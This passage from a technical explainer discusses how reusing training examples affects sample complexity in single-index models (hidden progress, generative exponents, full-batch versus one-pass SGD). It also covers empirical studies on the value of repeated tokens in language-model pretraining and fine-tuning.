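Since ‖x‖² is close to d, a step size of order 1/d makes w₁·x equal to cy for some constant c. Expanding h′ around 0 then turns the factor in front of x in the second step into

y·h′(cy) = h′(0)y + c·h″(0)y² + (c²/2)·h‴(0)y³ + …

The second step therefore contains powers of the label, although the loss function has not changed. These powers would be missing if the second step used a fresh example x′, because x·x′ is only about √d in size and has a random sign, so w₁·x′ would be small and unrelated to the new label.

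For φ(z) = z³ − 3z, the average of yx is zero, but the average of y³x is 324θ. A learner that averaged y³x over n examples would get 324θ plus noise of length about 3,400√(d/n), so the direction would begin to stand out once n exceeded about 110d. The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to d instead of d².

Dandi and colleagues call the effect of the first step "hidden progress". After this step, w may still have no overlap with θ, but its inner product with each example in the batch depends on that example's label. In the convex constructions where a second pass overfits, w also contains information about the sample, but there that information moves w towards a bad vector.

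Dandi and colleagues simulated training with d = 5,000, the link function z³ − 3z and batches of 15,000 examples. The network showed a clear overlap after two steps on the same batch, but learned nothing when each step used a fresh batch. Lee and colleagues then proved that a two-layer network can learn any polynomial link function from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm draws a new batch every two steps, so it uses each example twice. These results disproved a conjecture that reusing data could not reduce the number of examples needed below d^(k/2), which is a million for k = 3 and d = 10,000.

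Ordinary training returns to an example only after going through many others. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) reports a similar effect in this setting. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, derived the exact behaviour of multi-pass SGD when n and d grow in proportion. They find that the generative exponent replaces the information exponent in determining whether SGD can learn the target from order d examples.

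### Targets that stay hard

The generative exponent k⋆, introduced by Damian and colleagues, is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. For a polynomial link function φ, k⋆ is 2 if φ is even, meaning φ(−z) = φ(z), and 1 otherwise. With an even link, x and −x have the same label, so the average of x multiplied by any power of y is zero, and two steps on the same batch reveal nothing about the direction. In Dandi and colleagues' simulation with the fourth Hermite polynomial, neither method found the direction.

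Other link functions have generative exponents k⋆ above 2, and for these Lee and colleagues' method needs order d^(k⋆−1) examples. Damian and colleagues proved that efficient statistical-query methods need at least order d^(k⋆/2) examples, and constructed smooth link functions with arbitrarily large k⋆. Order d examples still determine θ in these problems, so the limit is computational. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that very noisy labels can produce a large gap between the number of examples that determine θ and the number that efficient methods need, even when k⋆ is at most 2.

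The gain from using a batch twice depends on the step size. The coefficient of y³ is proportional to c², where c is proportional to the size of the first step. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, prove that as this step shrinks, the requirement rises from the level set by k⋆ back to d^(k−1).

They also obtain a similar gain without reusing data. Their method first updates the neuron's output weight on an example and then its input weights, which produces a term in y². For z³ − 3z, the squared label has information exponent 2, so nearly d examples are enough. Changing the loss function so that one-pass SGD works with transformed labels has the same effect. The d^(k−1) requirement therefore applies to plain SGD with the squared loss, not to every method that uses fresh examples.

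Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, looked for an advantage of stored data that such changes cannot reproduce. They chose φ(z) = z², for which no transformation of the labels lowers the exponent below 2 and one-pass SGD needs order d log d examples. On the loss they study, full-batch gradient descent repeatedly multiplies w by the matrix

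A = (2/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ

and rescales it, which turns w towards the direction that A stretches most. On average, A multiplies θ by 6 and every perpendicular direction by 2. But with d = 10,000 and n = 50,000, the largest label is about 18, and that single example stretches its own direction by about 7. Gradient descent then follows the example instead of θ. Kovačević and colleagues prove that this method also fails if n is much smaller than d log d.

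If φ levels off above some large value, no single example can dominate. Full-batch gradient descent then needs only order d examples, whereas one-pass SGD with the same link function still needs d log d, at least for step sizes up to order 1/d. With the squared loss and a small starting vector, gradient descent finds θ exactly in order log d steps. It needs fewer examples than one-pass SGD by a factor of log d, which is about 9 for d = 10,000. Whether the difference is larger for harder link functions is an open question. For a class of two-layer networks, *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) derives a threshold for n/d that gradient descent must exceed to learn the hidden directions.

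### Repeated text in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. If pretraining goes through the text once and the text contains no duplicates, every batch is new to the model, as in one-pass SGD. When text is scarce, developers train for several passes, called epochs.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff and colleagues, used many controlled training runs to fit a formula in which tokens gradually lose value as they are repeated. It found that training for up to about four epochs on the same text is nearly as good as training on the same total amount of fresh text.

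Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated data more directly. They trained 175 models with 23 to 361 million parameters on web text for 1 to 16 epochs. For each run with repeats, they worked out how many fresh tokens would give the same loss on held-out text in a single epoch. The value of a repeated token is that number minus the run's unique tokens, divided by the number of repeated tokens, so it is 1 if repeats are as good as new text and 0 if they are worthless. The table gives approximate results for the shortest and longest training runs, where length is the number of training tokens per parameter, including repeats.

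| Tokens per parameter | Value with 2 epochs | Value with 8 epochs | Epochs at which the value falls to ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 or less | 4 to 5 |
| 300 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 10 |

Across all settings, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. More repetition can do harm. Chai and Xiong compared repeated runs with a single epoch on the same text where they could, and about a quarter of those repeated runs ended with a higher loss.

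Larger models benefit less from repetition if the amount of text stays the same. In training for four epochs on a billion unique tokens, a repeated token was worth on average 0.81 of a fresh one for a model with 59 million parameters, but 0.59 for a model with a billion. The four epochs were therefore equivalent to about 3.4 billion fresh tokens for the small model and 2.8 billion for the large one. With the text fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. The best number hardly changed when the amount of text grew in proportion to the model.

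The loss also depends on the order of the repeats. Replaying one portion of the text several times before moving to the next raised it by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same repeats over the whole run.

These figures are for one training recipe, and other recipes get more out of the same text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding random masking of the input to a strong penalty on the weights helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repeated epochs with stronger regularisation, larger models and averaging over several models. Extrapolating to unlimited computation, it estimates that this combination needs 5.17 times less text than its baseline to reach the same loss, starting from 200 million tokens.

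In fine-tuning, repeated data can work better than fresh data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3-7B on worked solutions with long chains of reasoning. For the same number of updates, many epochs on 200 solutions improved accuracy on mathematics and science questions more than one epoch on larger sets. These results are not comparable with the pretraining figures, because the experiment started from a pretrained model and measured correct answers instead of loss.

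None of these measurements tests the convex worst-case theorems. Those theorems show that there is a distribution on which a second pass of SGD ruins a good result. Web text need not be such a distribution, so a useful second epoch on it doesn't contradict them. Harm after many epochs doesn't confirm them either. The losses in a language model are not convex, and Chai and Xiong used the optimisers Muon and Adam with a decreasing step size, whereas the proofs concern plain SGD with a constant step size. The experiments also compare repeated text with fresh text, while the theorems compare the output with the best vector in the allowed set, whose risk nobody knows for a language model.

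The rule that rereading adds no information does not depend on convexity, so it also applies to language models. If a second epoch helps almost as much as new text, the first must have left much of the information in the text unused, as a single pass can in linear regression.
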